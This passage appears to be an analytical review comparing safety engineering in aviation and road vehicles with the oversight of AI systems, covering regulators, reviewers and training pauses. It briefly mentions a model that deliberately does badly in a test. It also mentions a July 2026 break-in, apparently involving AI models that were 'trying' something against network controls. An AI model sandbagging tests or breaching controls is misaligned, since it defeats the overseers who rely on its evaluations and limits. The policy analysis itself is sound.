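Developers can miss a hazard even when they mean to avoid it, as one AI example shows. American hospitals selected patients for extra care using a model that estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Black patients with the same conditions had spent less on care, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost to measure illness would introduce it.

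Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical about appointing official critics. In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew that the objections were part of the procedure. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence, and it helps if the organisation has agreed in advance which objections will stop the work. The Nimrod and 737 MAX failures are consistent with this view, since both projects had people whose job was to check.

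The paper is weaker as evidence about how dangerous AI companies are. It starts from disasters and looks back for their causes, leaving out organisations that were just as rushed but had no accident, so readers cannot tell from it how much rushing raises the risk. Its descriptions of AI practice rest largely on examples, with no count of how common each practice is. The paper is also not fully independent of the interview study, because Kroll and Smart worked on both.

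Kroll and colleagues also draw a boundary. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and want attention on how real systems and organisations fail. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly fits within that boundary. OpenAI's network controls and procedures failed, as they would expect, but an investigator who did not ask what the models were trying to do would have missed half of the explanation.

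### The strongest arguments on each side

Defenders of the present division can argue that a system needs an assessor who did not build it and gains nothing from its release. The interviews show how a company can overrule its own reviewers to meet launch targets. An assessor from another profession may also ask questions that nobody inside the company thinks to ask.

They can also point to the engineers' shared experience of accidents, since makers of chatbots have nothing comparable. Many items on pilots' checklists were added because of a particular crash. In 2022 the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights. Airlines already have systems for reporting incidents and learning from them, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) recommends bringing AI in airline operations under those systems instead of creating a separate discipline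 for it.

However, a long record of accidents is an advantage only to people who act on it. Most of the disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* happened in the older industries, and some of the same failures recurred decades later.

Critics can reply that the engineers' categories were made for other machines. Standards sort causes of harm into malfunctions, design limitations and attacks, and a model that deliberately does badly in a test belongs clearly to none of these. Engineers also like to freeze a design before they approve it, but the National Academies committee says that a system on the open road will keep encountering new things, such as unfamiliar vehicles, and that its makers must keep retraining it. Ullrich and colleagues suggest a compromise in which cars do not learn while driving. Developers would instead retrain them offline and have them rechecked at intervals, much as German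 cars go through periodic inspections. That would fit the engineers' habits, but each retrained model would need new evidence.

Consensus is also slow, though the table of delays cannot show how much harm this does. A more serious objection is that safety engineers earned their authority on older technology. If Downer is right that airliners are safe mainly because their designs change slowly, the profession's record is weak evidence of its ability to judge a new design. People who study learned systems brought all four problems in the table to light, and a process that consulted only safety engineers would probably have identified them even later.

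Engineers' verification methods mostly fail on a trained network, but their hazard analysis carries over much better because it depends on understanding what surrounds the software. This is why Rismani and colleagues could find plausible hazards without examining the model's internals. Engineers therefore have a strong claim to authority over how a company looks for hazards. They have a weaker claim over how to interpret a language model's test results, which requires people who know how models can mislead their testers.

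### Where a regulator can refuse

The effect of this scrutiny depends on whether an objection can keep a product off the market. A maker of airliners has to involve the FAA early in development and cannot sell an aircraft the agency has not approved. Regulators have so far kept machine-learned components out of the most critical functions, which protects even against hazards that no committee has described but also delays any benefit from those components. Regulatory approval fails as a safeguard if the regulator does not have the facts, as happened with the 737 MAX.

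American carmakers certify their own vehicles. According to the National Academies, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, usually becomes involved near the end of development. It can order a recall after a problem appears. The difference in safety between flying and driving does not measure what these powers achieve, because airliners, unlike cars, have professional crews.

Uber's test cars are a better comparison, because Uber tested the same technology in two states with different rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 of the cars because Uber had not applied for the permit the state required. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which required no permit, and the fatal crash in Tempe happened 15 months later. California might not have prevented that death, since it gave Uber a permit in March 2017 without finding the faults in the software. But permit holders there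 had to report collisions and the occasions when a driver took over, so outsiders would have had reports to examine.

For frontier models, the decision to stop still rests largely with the developer. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its training pause of September 2026. By contrast, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that November, the state set the condition for their return. OpenAI's pause may have been well judged, but a company under more financial pressure could have ended it sooner, and nobody outside the company would have had the power to object.

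The same weakness exists inside companies. Several of Rismani and colleagues' interviewees said that reviewers could identify a risk but lacked the power to act on it. Some remedies would take months or years, and whether anyone carried them out depended on the product team's priorities. In aviation, by contrast, if the FAA considers a hazard catastrophic, the aircraft stays on the ground until the manufacturer has dealt with it, even if the remedy is expensive.
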